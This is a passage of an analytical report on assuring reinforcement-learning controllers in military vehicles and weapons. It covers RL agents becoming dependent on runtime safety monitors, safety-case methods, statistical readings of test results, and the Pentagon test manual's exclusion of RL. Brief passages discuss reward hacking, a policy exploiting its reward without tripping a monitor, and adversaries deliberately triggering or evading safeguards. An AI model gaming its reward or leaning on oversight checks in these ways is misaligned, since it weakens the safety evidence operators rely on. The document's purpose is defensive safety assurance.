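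Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the monitor, and that chance plays a large part, because agents with the same setup but different random seeds could turn out differently. Penalizing agents for triggering the monitor made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. Across all the experiments, the agents that performed most consistently had trained without a monitor and with a penalty for breaking the limits. The team recommends combining a monitor with a penalty when training has to be safe throughout.

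*Learning When to Act* (2026) makes a stronger case for training with a monitor. Its policies also choose how long to wait before the next control update, and longer waits reduce communication. When the researchers removed the monitor and its penalty, the average wait fell on all three simulated tasks, and control became substantially less accurate on two of them. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the average wait fell from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds. The researchers regard the monitor as a floor that the policy can use after deployment. That design is reasonable if the monitor always works, but it deliberately lets the policy depend on the monitor.

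How often a policy depends on its monitor matters because monitors can fail too. Suppose a monitor fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and each failure causes an accident. If the policy needs the monitor once in 1,000 missions, there is one accident in a million missions. If it needs the monitor five times per mission, there is one accident in about 200 missions. Testers should therefore record how often the monitor intervenes, and run the policy in simulation with the monitor off.

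There is little evidence from flight. Engineers flew a limiter on the X-62A with a human pilot in the loop, and the official announcements about the aircraft's AI flights do not report how often its safety trip system disengaged an agent. Neither the limiter's flight testing nor the announcements show how a limiter and an RL policy behave together over many missions.

### Can a monitor replace assurance of the policy?

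The monitor can remove the need to assure the policy against a particular hazard if engineers can state the limit in measurable terms, the sensors can measure it in time, and the backup can always respect it. Collisions with fixed obstacles, breaches of geofences (boundaries that a vehicle must not cross), and structural overloads often meet these conditions. If a limiter holds an aircraft to 9 g, a policy that commands 12 g cannot overload the wings. For hazards like these, a simple monitor provides better evidence of safety than any feasible number of test runs, provided the policy does not trigger it constantly.

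The argument fails when harm depends on what something is or on what the mission requires. A monitor can stop a defensive gun from firing into a forbidden sector. Inside the permitted sector, safety depends on whether the radar contact is a missile or a friendly aircraft, and position and speed may not be enough to tell which. A monitor that had to identify the contact would probably need a trained classifier, which would bring back the problem the monitor was supposed to remove. Bloomfield and colleagues also accept that monitoring behaviour is not feasible where engineers cannot easily define the acceptable range. A monitor would also miss goal misgeneralisation if the vehicle reached the wrong depot without coming near any limit.

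A monitor can fail to enforce even a simple limit if its sensor data is wrong. If the monitor and the policy use the same range sensor, one jamming signal can corrupt the data that both receive. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend different types of sensor and separate computers. They calculate that a majority vote of five independent sensors, each with precision and recall of 0.9, would raise both measures to 0.991. But sensors are seldom fully independent. If dust stopped all five from detecting anything 2% of the time, the majority would miss about 2.8% of objects instead of 0.9%.

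Their templates add two more kinds of guard. An environmental guard checks whether conditions still resemble those in training, for example with a light sensor that stops a drone from flying in the dark. A health guard changes the inputs slightly and checks whether the learned component's output stays the same. Neither is enough by itself. A network can give a stable answer to an input unlike anything in its training, so a health guard may miss the cases an environmental guard is meant to catch.

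Making the monitor more sensitive creates other dangers. A monitor that checks ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in 100,000 checks will stop the vehicle needlessly about every three hours. Requiring three alarms in a row would prevent most false stops, but it would delay the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that an attacker might trigger a guard on purpose. For example, an enemy who knew the 46-metre rule could halt a supply convoy by putting a few cardboard boxes in its path.

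The argument also depends on a safe backup, and some situations have none. A ground vehicle can usually stop, but stopping may be the worst choice under fire or with a heavy truck following closely. An aircraft can't stop, and it may not have enough fuel to return to base. If a gun defending a ship holds fire, it protects friendly aircraft but leaves the ship open to an incoming missile. A backup that could handle such cases would have to weigh one danger against another, as the policy does, and would need much the same evidence before anyone could trust it.

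## Building a safety argument for a reinforcement learning component

When an official decides whether to field a vehicle steered by RL, the programme may have thousands of simulated runs, a few live trials, a proof about one property of the policy and a monitor that brakes before a collision. Each covers only part of the risk and depends on its own assumptions. An assurance case (or safety case, when the claim is about safety) explains how the evidence fits together and gives reviewers specific claims to challenge.

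### Claims, evidence and doubts

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence establishes trustworthy facts, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A safety claim also needs a context. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, point out that such a claim can hold only for a particular system, role and environment.

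For the York goods vehicle, one strand of a case might look like this:

- Claim: the vehicle reaches its goal with energy left on at least 60% of missions.
- Context: the ground has one fixed obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all in random places.
- Evidence: the vehicle succeeded on 304 of 500 simulated runs.
- Argument: the runs are a fair sample of missions, and the simulator behaves like the real ground.
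- Doubts: 500 runs may be too few, and the real ground may be softer.

Adelard, a British safety consultancy, made doubts a formal part of the argument templates it wrote for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Bloomfield and colleagues call these doubts defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a second batch of runs with 50% success. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the support for the claim, such as a simulator that nobody has compared with real ground. They suggest looking for defeaters by writing a counter-case to refute the claim.

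They also require a side claim wherever an argument divides a claim into smaller ones, to justify treating the smaller claims as enough. For the goods vehicle, the side claim would have to be that meeting its three requirements makes it acceptably safe. That claim is false anywhere people walk, because none of the requirements concerns people on foot.

Doubts about sub-claims also add up. If a main claim needs four independent sub-claims and reviewers are 95% confident in each, they can be only about 81% confident in all four. Real safety cases seldom contain such figures, because nobody knows how to put a percentage on how likely a list of hazards is to be complete. Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating confidence a research topic and expect a qualitative judgement in many situations.

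### From AMLAS to AMLAS-RL

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for machine learning components. The method specifies the evidence and arguments that developers need at each stage of their work, with a process for producing the evidence and a set of patterns for the arguments. A pattern is an argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. Paterson and colleagues report applications in healthcare, automotive and aerospace, and use a road-sign detector as their worked example. They warn that reusing an argument where it does not apply can be dangerous.

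AMLAS is primarily for supervised learning from a fixed dataset. Imrie and colleagues adapted it for RL as AMLAS-RL, keeping its six stages.

| Stage | AMLAS for supervised learning | AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Assign system safety requirements to the component | No change |
| 2. Requirements | Translate them into measures such as acceptable false negatives | Requirements describe whole sequences of behaviour |
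| 3. Data | Build datasets for training, testing and verification | Write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and choose one | Record the reward function and any cost function as well |
| 5. Verification | Test on data the model has not seen | Follow the verification plan and use measures other than reward |
| 6. Deployment | Test in the full system and log wrong outputs | Log the sequence of states that led to each failure |

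In stage 2, the York team identified which of the goods vehicle's requirements can conflict with its task of reaching the goal. These were avoiding unsafe zones and avoiding the obstacle, and the team highlighted both for the engineers who would write the reward function. In stage 6, the team planned to look for learned habits that break no requirement, such as always driving in reverse, which could be dangerous for some loads.

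Because the developers did not see the verification plan, they could not train specifically for the 250 runs that started beside the obstacle. After the vehicle did badly on those runs, Imrie and colleagues advised going back to stage 3 to reconsider all three plans. Once the developers know about the close starts, the verification team needs to test the next version under new conditions that the developers have not seen.

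The order of the stages is also awkward for RL. Developers settle the training plan in stage 3 and write the reward function in stage 4, but the reward function influences which states the agent visits and therefore what data it learns from. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and leave it for future work. Until they resolve it, a sensible team would recheck its stage 3 arguments after every change to the reward function.

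The worked example assumes that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, so it needs no evidence that the results carry over to real terrain. Providing that evidence would probably be the hardest part of a military safety case. The York team intends to repeat the exercise with a physical robot. Another team has already written a safety case for an RL component on real hardware, a Quanser research car, but Imrie and colleagues note that that team applied only three AMLAS stages, and only after the component had been built.

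### What the vehicle's results support

Imrie and colleagues treat the general verification runs as showing that the vehicle meets its requirements. It arrived on 304 of 500 runs, when 300 would have been enough. A 95% confidence interval for a success rate *p̂* observed in *n* runs is approximately

*p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*) = 0.608 ± 1.96 √(0.608 × 0.392/500) = 0.608 ± 0.043

The true success rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 56.5% to 65.1%, so the runs do not establish that it is at least 60%. A vehicle with a true rate of 58% would still arrive at least 300 times in about one in five batches of 500 runs.

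| Test | Runs | Success rate | 95% interval | Average timesteps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' internal test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 57.2% to 63.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| General verification | 500 | 60.8% | 56.5% to 65.1% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verification near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 51.5% to 63.7% | 23.48 | 7.6% |

The team would need about 14,300 runs to bring the lower end of the interval up to 60% if the observed rate were 60.8%, but only about 350 if it were 65%. Like the zero-failure rule for rare accidents, this calculation favours a policy that is comfortably inside its limit before testing begins.

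The interval for the runs near the obstacle also includes 60%, so they do not prove that the vehicle misses its success requirement there. But the developer has to show that the vehicle is safe, and neither batch does that. The increase in unsafe time from 15.51 to 23.48 timesteps is more worrying, though judging how much of it is due to chance would require knowing how much the runs varied. The results firmly support only the claim that the vehicle meets the 10% collision limit, and only for random starts, where the interval is 3.4% to 7.4%. Near the obstacle, the interval extends to 10.9%.

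As with the internal test, the average does not show how many runs broke the limit of 20 timesteps. The 500 general runs spent a total of 7,755 timesteps in unsafe zones. That total is possible if no run broke the limit, but also if 369 runs spent 21 timesteps each. The team could find the actual number by counting the runs above 20 timesteps in its existing records.

The three requirements also barely cover missions that fail without a collision. In the general runs, 60.8% ended in arrival and 5.4% in collision, so the vehicle must have run out of energy in the other 33.8%. Successful missions in the internal test finished with an average of 161 of their 250 units of energy left, so the vehicles that ran out usually did not fall just slightly short. They may have circled or got stuck. An army would have to send someone to collect a stranded vehicle, possibly under fire, but the York hazard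 study covered the danger of recovery only for damaged vehicles.

The verification team also used model checking. It reduced the vehicle's situation to four variables, namely the status of its journey, its remaining energy, and its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones. It then used 5,000 simulated runs to estimate the probabilities of moving between these simplified states, from which the program PRISM calculated a success rate of 60.4%. The probabilities came from the same policy in the same simulator, so this result is not independent confirmation. Even if all 5,000 runs had been scored directly and gave 60.4%, the 95% confidence interval would be 59.0% to 61.8%.

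The simplification can also hide danger. Suppose that half the vehicles 0.3 metres from the obstacle are heading towards it and crash 20% of the time, while the other half are heading away and never crash. The simplified state does not record direction, so the model gives every vehicle at that distance a 10% chance of crashing. That is correct on average but wrong for both groups, and a mission that always approached the obstacle head-on would be twice as dangerous as the model predicts.

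### Errors in the written specification

The York paper also shows why someone other than a specification's author should check it. The paper defines the total reward as progress minus cost, *R* = *r* − *c*, but prints the costs as negative numbers: −0.1 for a timestep in an unsafe zone and −10 for a collision. Subtracting a negative number increases the total, so the formula as printed adds 10 to the reward for a collision. Ignoring discounting, it also adds 50 for staying in an unsafe zone through all 500 timesteps of a training episode, whereas driving three metres to the goal would add only 3 if each metre of progress earned 1.

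The low collision rates suggest that the training code had the signs right. The formulas for model checking swap the codes for collision and arrival, as described earlier. They also wrongly count the vehicle as having arrived only when its distance from the goal is exactly zero, which almost never happens in a continuous space. A working program would need to accept any position within some radius of the goal.

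Ambiguous wording can weaken a safety requirement. The hazard study's figure of around 20 timesteps in unsafe zones was a total for the mission, but the requirement that the vehicle "will not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 timesteps" could refer to a single visit. Under that reading, a vehicle that spent 15 timesteps in each of two zones would pass, even though its total of 30 exceeds the figure that worried the engineers.

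Testing does not reliably catch such mistakes, because the tests check the component against the same specification. A reviewer can catch many of them by working a simple case through each formula by hand. For example, a vehicle that crashes on its first step should score badly, and one that parks beside the goal should count as having arrived. Simple arithmetic can also expose errors in the evidence. The reported collision rate in the internal test is 7.56% of 1,000 runs, which would be 75.6 runs, so either the percentage or the number of runs is wrong.

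### Finding hazards in an end-to-end policy

A safety argument depends on a good list of hazards. Engineers usually compile one by examining each component of a system in turn, which is difficult when a single network turns sensor readings directly into commands. Senczyszyn and colleagues at Michigan Technological University developed the Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP) to address this problem, working with the company ARiA and engineers from the US Army's Armaments Center. The Army funded the work under a contract on machine learning in armaments systems.

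RLQP has seven steps: requirements, simulator, reward function, training, evaluation, comparison of candidate agents, and integration into a system. Use in the field then generates new requirements. The Systems Engineering Research Center (2025), a university research centre that works for the Pentagon, describes RLQP as groundwork for a qualification standard, so it cannot yet be used to pass or fail a contractor.

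For the hazard analysis within RLQP, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapted System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can occur even when every part works as designed. Analysts normally begin with a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. An RL policy has no such internal structure to draw, so RL-STPA divides the mission into phases instead. The team demonstrated it on a simulated drone delivering packages in a forest:

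1. Define the losses, hazards and constraints. One hazard was flying too close to an obstacle, and the matching constraint was to stay at least 0.25 metres away.
2. Divide the mission into phases. These were take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.
3. List the unsafe actions in each phase. The drone might fail to dodge an obstacle, dodge when nothing is there, dodge too late or dodge too weakly.
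4. Test each phase with disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and delayed commands, to find out which unsafe actions occur and when.
5. Set limits on where the drone may fly, or change its training, and repeat the analysis.

The team trained the drone on the entire mission but scored each phase separately. For obstacle avoidance, the score was −5 × (0.25 − *d*)/0.25, where *d* is the distance from the obstacle in metres. A drone 0.1 metres from an obstacle would score −3. Because this score excludes progress towards the destination, a fast delivery cannot compensate for a near miss, as it could if both counted towards a single reward.

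The drone flew 20 runs past a single tree at each wind level:

| Wind speed | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The success rate fell to 90% in still air with three trees instead of one. Most failures came from dodging with the wrong force. An engineer can use this finding to identify a specific weakness and remedy.

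The demonstration's conclusion is much weaker. Senczyszyn and colleagues judge the drone safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. But one of 20 runs at that speed failed, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%. In still air, the drone also came within 0.25 metres of the tree, which the team defines as a hazard, although it did not crash. The team's 2025 slides give the same success rates but report that the drone did not come that close in still air, so a reviewer would need the flight records to know which account is right.

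The paper describes adding wind to the training but leaves out the results. The slides report that retraining raised the success rate from 55% to 95%, but not whether the retrained drone still flew as well around three trees.

Dividing a mission into phases can miss some failures. The team identified the phases from successful flights, so a phase that occurs only when something goes wrong, such as recovering after a loss of GPS, would not appear. Each obstacle-avoidance test also began at a fixed distance from the obstacle. In a real mission, the drone would enter that phase from wherever the previous one had left it, perhaps too fast or badly off course. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on choosing phases manually and cannot guarantee a complete list of failures. Testers could reduce the problem by starting each phase from states recorded in full missions, including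 failed ones.

### Questions, objectives and templates

SAFE-RL requires developers to answer 17 questions and support each answer with evidence. Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, grouped the questions under three goals: readiness for the real world, risk management and human control. One question is whether the system can detect situations unlike those it was trained on, and another is whether a human overseer sees the factors that matter most for safety.

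Three RL specialists tried the questions on their own projects, two involving small drones and one involving small ground vehicles. To detect unfamiliar situations, one drone specialist proposed measuring the Mahalanobis distance between each new observation and the training data, a measure that accounts for how readings vary together. If a drone in training tilted steeply only when flying fast, a steep tilt at low speed would register as unusual, even though each reading is ordinary by itself. The other drone specialist admitted having no complete answer, which was arguably the most valuable response in the trial because it identified a gap.

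However, both drone specialists in the trial were co-authors who had helped refine the questions, and Dearstyne and colleagues do not report whether any answer led to a design change.

SCSC-153B, from the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, sets objectives for autonomous systems and lets developers choose how to meet them. It was revised partly to accommodate RL. One objective was reworded because its phrase "training, test and verification data" implied supervised learning.

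The new RL material raises the option of using separate simulators for training and evaluation, but says this is likely to be expensive. For test coverage, it suggests counting the pairs of states and actions that the agent has tried, with repeats where the reward is random. This suits a small problem better than a real vehicle. If a tester sorted each of the goods vehicle's 48 range readings into just "near" and "far", there would be 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion, combinations. Many are physically impossible, but too many would remain to test them all.

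SCSC-153B also illustrates how to adjust effort to the level of risk, but the illustration could mislead an RL programme. Its example of a low-criticality component is one supervised by a highly reliable monitor, and at that level it does not call for performance measures that resist reward hacking. A policy can exploit its reward without crossing any limit that the monitor enforces, so an RL programme should keep those measures even when it has a good monitor.

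The Safety Critical Systems Club says that developers have applied the objectives to several projects but does not consider them "proven through use". Those projects used the previous edition, which lacked the RL material, so they provide no evidence about that material. The club's working group (SASWG) has since published *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024).

Adelard's templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, monitors, a learned sensor and changes after deployment. At two workshops, staff from the MOD and Dstl and outside experts from the US and Germany looked for defeaters in the templates. The sensor template concerns detecting objects, so it would not transfer directly to an RL controller. A programme could replace it with an AMLAS-RL argument and keep much of the rest, including the template for changes after deployment, which developers will need whenever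 they retrain an RL policy.

| Approach | What it provides | What people have tried it on |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS-RL | Six stages of evidence and argument | One simulated goods vehicle |
| RLQP and RL-STPA | A qualification process and a hazard analysis | One simulated delivery drone |
| SAFE-RL | 17 questions that require evidence | Two small-drone projects and one ground-vehicle project |
| SCSC-153B | Objectives, with notes on RL | Unnamed projects, using the edition before the RL notes |
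| Adelard templates | Argument structures and lists of doubts | Expert workshops; the worked component is a sensor |

None of these approaches has a published record of use on a fielded military system with an RL controller. They serve different purposes, so a programme can combine them. RL-STPA can supply hazards for the first stage of AMLAS-RL, SAFE-RL's questions can expose gaps, and defeaters can test the finished argument. The MOD's JSP 936 allows this.

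### When a safety case becomes paperwork

A contractor selling a vehicle has an incentive to write an assurance case that supports fielding it. A template makes this easier because someone can fill it in without thinking hard about the vehicle. Dearstyne and colleagues add that traditional assurance cases may reinforce bias, since writing one means affirming claims rather than questioning them. The Systems Engineering Research Center reports that the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, Matthew Kuan Johnson, described tools that help developers assemble assurance cases. Such tools may save a good team time, but they could worsen the problem because they also let a careless team produce a persuasive document faster.

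Bloomfield and colleagues reply that a template need not work like a fill-in-the-blanks will. They offer theirs as scaffolding and discuss the problems each part of the argument has to address. Lee and colleagues argue that a safety case is useful beyond compliance, because explicit claims and comparisons discipline people's reasoning about harms that have not happened yet. They also want the case to change with the system, with each round of testing automatically updating the evidence.

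Automatic updates would help with a policy that developers retrain every month, since a reviewer could see that the 500 runs belonged to an older version, but they would not reveal a missing hazard or an ambiguous requirement. There is little evidence that writing a safety case makes an RL system safer. None of the trials of AMLAS-RL, RL-STPA and SAFE-RL compared projects with and without the method.

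If an unfavourable result cannot change the decision, the safety case is probably just paperwork. The York vehicle did poorly near its obstacle, and the process sent it back for more work. The forest drone broke its separation limit in still air, but its developers judged it safe in those conditions anyway, though they added a penalty for flying too close. A programme can make such a judgement less likely by writing down which results would defeat each claim before testing starts, and by giving someone outside the development team the authority to reject the case if one of those results occurs.

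## How scope decisions change which risks are covered

Whether anyone asks a programme for a safety argument depends partly on which documents cover its controller. The Pentagon's operational testing manual excludes reinforcement learning (RL). An official could reasonably defend that decision and would be partly right.

### The argument for exclusion

1. Procedures for testing RL are immature.
2. Binding but poor procedures give false confidence, which is worse than having none.
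3. Other testing rules still apply to any system that contains an RL component.
4. The department will update the manual once the procedures mature.
5. Therefore the manual should leave RL out for now.

In the manual, the Department of Defense mentions only the immature procedures and the future update. The argument also depends on poor procedures being harmful, since otherwise the department could write cautious rules now and improve them later. It depends too on other rules applying, since otherwise troops could receive vehicles that nobody had tested.

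There is good evidence that the procedures are immature. No published method for assuring RL has a track record on a fielded military system. Bunch and colleagues found remedies for individual problems in the literature, but no solution to all the problems likely in a broad military application. But they studied RL that would help a commander run a campaign, which is much harder to test than a controller for one machine. They suggest that the Pentagon consider starting with narrow AI on smaller problems. A policy that switches a field generator between four settings is about as narrow as RL gets. The manual excludes it along with the campaign planner, even though engineers could run it on a real generator for weeks at little risk.

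Immaturity is also a matter of degree. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the Department of Defense's developmental testing office, describes the methods and tools for assessing AI-enabled systems in general as "still emerging". That includes image classifiers, yet the department wrote binding procedures for those. Justifying the exclusion therefore requires a threshold of maturity that supervised learning (SL) reaches and RL does not, and the manual gives none. Procedures also mature partly through use, so the department will find it harder to learn which methods work if no programme has to record how it tested an RL controller.

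The argument's strongest point is that applying the manual's classifier metrics to RL could create false confidence. A programme could record a good driver's choices in 10,000 situations and report that its policy agrees with 97% of them. That figure would look like a classifier's accuracy but would be a poor guide to how often the vehicle crashes. If such a test passes 95% of safe policies and 90% of unsafe ones, and half of all policies are unsafe, then about 49% of the policies that pass are unsafe. The programme would still have a pass on file, even though it is almost worthless as evidence of safety.

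But the manual could impose duties that produce no score, such as requiring the contractor to hand over the reward function, identify the training simulator and keep at least one measure of failure out of training. Officials would be unlikely to mistake these for proof that the vehicle is safe. Leaving RL out can also give false confidence, because an official who reads a thorough and favourable report on the vehicle's camera software may assume that somebody examined the steering just as carefully.

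Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98 still requires operational testing whatever the training method. Troops will notice if a vehicle often hits things, but they may well miss a rarer fault. If a vehicle fails on one mission in 100, a 60-mission trial has a 55% chance of ending without a failure. Testers need to know about the reward function and the simulator because whole-system trials are usually too short to find such faults by chance.

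The promise of an update is the weakest part, because the office that issued the manual has since lost most of its staff. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) counted 94 employees before the cut, 82 of them civilians. According to a letter to Hegseth from two Democratic members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The counts probably differ because some posts were vacant. An explicit exclusion is still better than a vague rule that testers ignore, and the department can amend a manual more easily than Congress can amend a law.

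The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whom the manual makes responsible for issuing AI testing methods, is also short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that only three of 10 authorised posts in Responsible AI, the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, were filled in February 2026. People in these posts would not necessarily write the rules for RL, but their division's work includes test and evaluation, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

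The argument therefore supports leaving pass marks for RL out of the manual, since nobody yet knows what they should be. It does not justify omitting disclosure and record-keeping requirements, which would take little effort and help the procedures mature.

### Forbidden, unregulated or left to judgement

The manual governs testing and does not ban any technology. A cautious programme manager might still read "does not apply" as a ban on RL in fielded systems, because the department offers no approved way to test it. That manager might then give up a controller that was safer than the alternative, or keep it and call it something else.

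The department's other testing rules still bind the programme, so a contractor would make the opposite mistake by arguing that RL is unregulated and so nobody can demand evidence about the policy.

The text is most consistent with leaving the matter to testers' judgement. They must assess the vehicle, but they can choose how to examine its policy and may borrow suitable parts of the manual. How well this works depends on their expertise. Bunch and colleagues think the Pentagon lacks people with specialised RL skills and struggles to keep them, because the field is so competitive and well paid. An expert could manage without a manual, but a team with no expert may not know to ask for the reward function.

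Testers also have to judge how much of the vehicle the exclusion covers. Both the manual's wording and the consequences favour excluding only the RL component. If one RL component exempted the whole vehicle from the manual, a contractor could avoid the rules for a camera classifier by using RL to train the battery controller. The manual would then no longer require an independent test dataset for the classifier, even if the classifier missed pedestrians at dusk.

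Excluding only the component leaves a smaller gap. The manual tells testers to evaluate AI models as part of the complete system, so they would still see what the policy makes the vehicle do. If the vehicle swerved off the road on two of 60 missions, testers would record the swerves, but they would need details of the training to find out whether the cause was the reward function, the simulator or a faulty sensor. The manual helps them get those details only for the models it covers.

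### Hard cases for a rule about training methods

Developers sometimes copy a large trained network into a smaller one that fits the vehicle's computer. They run the RL policy, record what it does in many situations, and train the small network by SL to do the same. Because the copy learned from labelled examples, a rule based on training method brings it within the manual, and testers can easily calculate its accuracy. But the labels are the original policy's actions, so accuracy only measures how often the copy matches that policy. If the original learned to save time by going through a narrow gap where the vehicle hits something on 5% of missions, a copy with 99.9% accuracy will probably do so too. Its high score would create the false confidence that excluding RL is supposed to prevent. The manual tells testers to consider what compressing a model might change, but this fault was already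 in the original policy.

A second difficulty arises when an SL component feeds an RL controller. Suppose a camera classifier reports obstacles ten times a second and gives many false alarms, so the controller learns in training to brake only after three reports in a row. The supplier then delivers a new classifier that has better precision and recall, the metrics the manual names, but reports only five times a second. The time between the first and third reports grows from 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, so at 20 metres per second the vehicle travels another 4 metres before it brakes. Tests of the classifier alone would not reveal this. The manual requires test planners to consider the combined outcome of all the models in a system, which would catch the problem if they counted the RL controller as one of the models.

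The exclusion can also remove a test that works, as it may for language models. Companies usually train a language model on a large body of text and then tune it by RL, often with a reward based on people's ratings of its answers. Suppose an army uses one to sort incoming messages into urgent and routine. Analysts can label 1,000 old messages and calculate the model's precision and recall, so the manual's procedures suit the task. Yet the manual may exclude the model because it was tuned by RL, and perhaps also because it is generative AI. This may become common. GAO examined Pentagon projects that included agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, usually with a language model.

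Training methods can also change during a system's life. Suppose a contractor uses supervised learning to train a steering controller on recordings of army drivers, and testers evaluate it under the manual. Two years later, engineers use reinforcement learning to adapt it to snow. On a strict reading, the manual stops applying to the controller just when its behaviour changes. However, the manual requires programmes to set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. A programme could write the contract so that this duty continues whatever training method engineers use later.

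The method last used to train a component is a poor guide to the tests it needs. Testers would learn more by asking whether a reward shaped its behaviour at any stage, whether it operates in a closed loop, and whether its outputs can be compared with known correct answers. The copied policy and the snow controller would then get the tests that suit RL, while the message sorter would get a classifier's tests and a check for reward hacking.

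### Function, risk and tailoring

A rule that defines its scope by technique would treat an RL policy that fires a defensive gun the same as one that runs a base's generators, but would treat hand-written software for an identical gun differently. The advantage of such a rule is that it can give testers advice specific to RL.

A rule based on function, like the one in Directive 3000.09, would treat the two guns alike but leave out the generators, even if they powered a field hospital.

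A rule based on risk would cover the guns and the hospital's generators, and leave out generators that only heat a storeroom. But someone would have to estimate each risk before doing the tests that would reveal it, and a contractor would have an incentive to estimate low. Rating only the severity of the worst plausible accident would reduce the problem, because engineers can usually describe such an accident without knowing how likely it is.

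The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 covers RL but lets teams tailor its requirements. All the requirements apply unless someone decides to reduce them. This default is the policy's biggest difference from the US manual, under which a programme that makes no decision has no duties for its RL component.

Tailoring works badly if the team lacks RL skills. The team might keep the checks on datasets and drop those on the simulator, which usually matter more for RL. Outsiders could judge the policy better if the UK Ministry of Defence published how often teams reduce the requirements for RL, and why. This information would fit in a report by the ministry's Responsible AI Senior Officers, such as *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which covers progress since 2024.

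The best arrangement would probably use a component's function and the severity of its potential failures to decide whether it needs special scrutiny, and its training history to decide which tests it gets. A gun controlled by an RL policy and a gun controlled by hand-written code would both be in scope, but only the RL gun's developers would have to explain a reward function.

### Which hazards the documents cover

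The exclusion matters more for some hazards than for others. The table covers four hazards explained in earlier sections, plus drift. Drift is a change over time in the conditions a system meets or in the model itself, and it makes old test results less relevant. Worn tyres or an enemy's new tactics can cause it. The table assumes that the manual excludes only the RL component and still covers the vehicle around it.

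| Hazard | Manual 5000.101, for an SL component | Manual 5000.101, for an RL component | Other binding US documents | US developmental testing guidebooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | None | None | None found | Advisory: diagnosis and early tests |
| Simulator error | Binding | Only through tests of the whole vehicle | Binding where the simulator supplies official test results | Advisory: varied simulator settings |
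| Exploitation by an opponent | Binding: tests with attacks on AI | Only through tests of the whole vehicle | Binding in general terms: realistic threats | Advisory: automated searches for faults |
| Fleet-wide failure | None | None | None found | None found |
| Drift | Binding: detection and triggers for new tests | Only through tests of the whole vehicle | Binding in general terms: testing continues after fielding | Advisory: retests of systems that keep learning |

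If the exclusion covered the whole vehicle, every entry in the RL column would be "none".

The manual has no provision on reward hacking for any kind of component, so deleting the exclusion would not by itself require anyone to look for it. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems covers reward hacking, but only as advice. The manual also has no provision on fleet-wide failure, a gap that affects supervised learning as much as reinforcement learning.

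The exclusion matters most where an opponent exploits the policy or conditions drift. For the systems it covers, the manual requires live fire tests that include evasion (deceiving the AI) and data poisoning (tampering with its data). It also requires test organisations to enable timely detection of drift. Testers could do most of this for an RL policy today, because none of it depends on having known correct answers to compare against.

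Directive 3000.09 and the UK's JSP 936, which the table leaves out, give some systems further protection. The Department of Defense's autonomous systems guidebook (2025) has sections on the directive and the simulation instruction, so testers who follow it should at least find the binding rules.

### Who checks

Even a binding rule depends on people who check whether programmes follow it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the 2025 cuts reduced the operational test office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Staff told the auditors that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that the loss of expertise made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The staff have an interest in saying this, but the numbers support them. According to Senator Warren's office, the list previously held 265 programmes.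 That was about two for each authorised civilian post, compared with almost six now.

Only programmes on the oversight list need the director's approval to depart from the manual, so choosing which programmes to list is also a scope decision. In February 2026, the list included 15 of roughly 110 projects in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and quick fielding. Some of the office's staff told GAO they worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid certain operational and live fire tests. An RL controller in one of the other 95 or so projects could therefore fall outside both the manual and the list.

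GAO's October report gives a rare view of how projects apply general AI guidance. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the 2021 Responsible AI tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and six had identified risks in operational use. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, and that some of the projects were at an early stage (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

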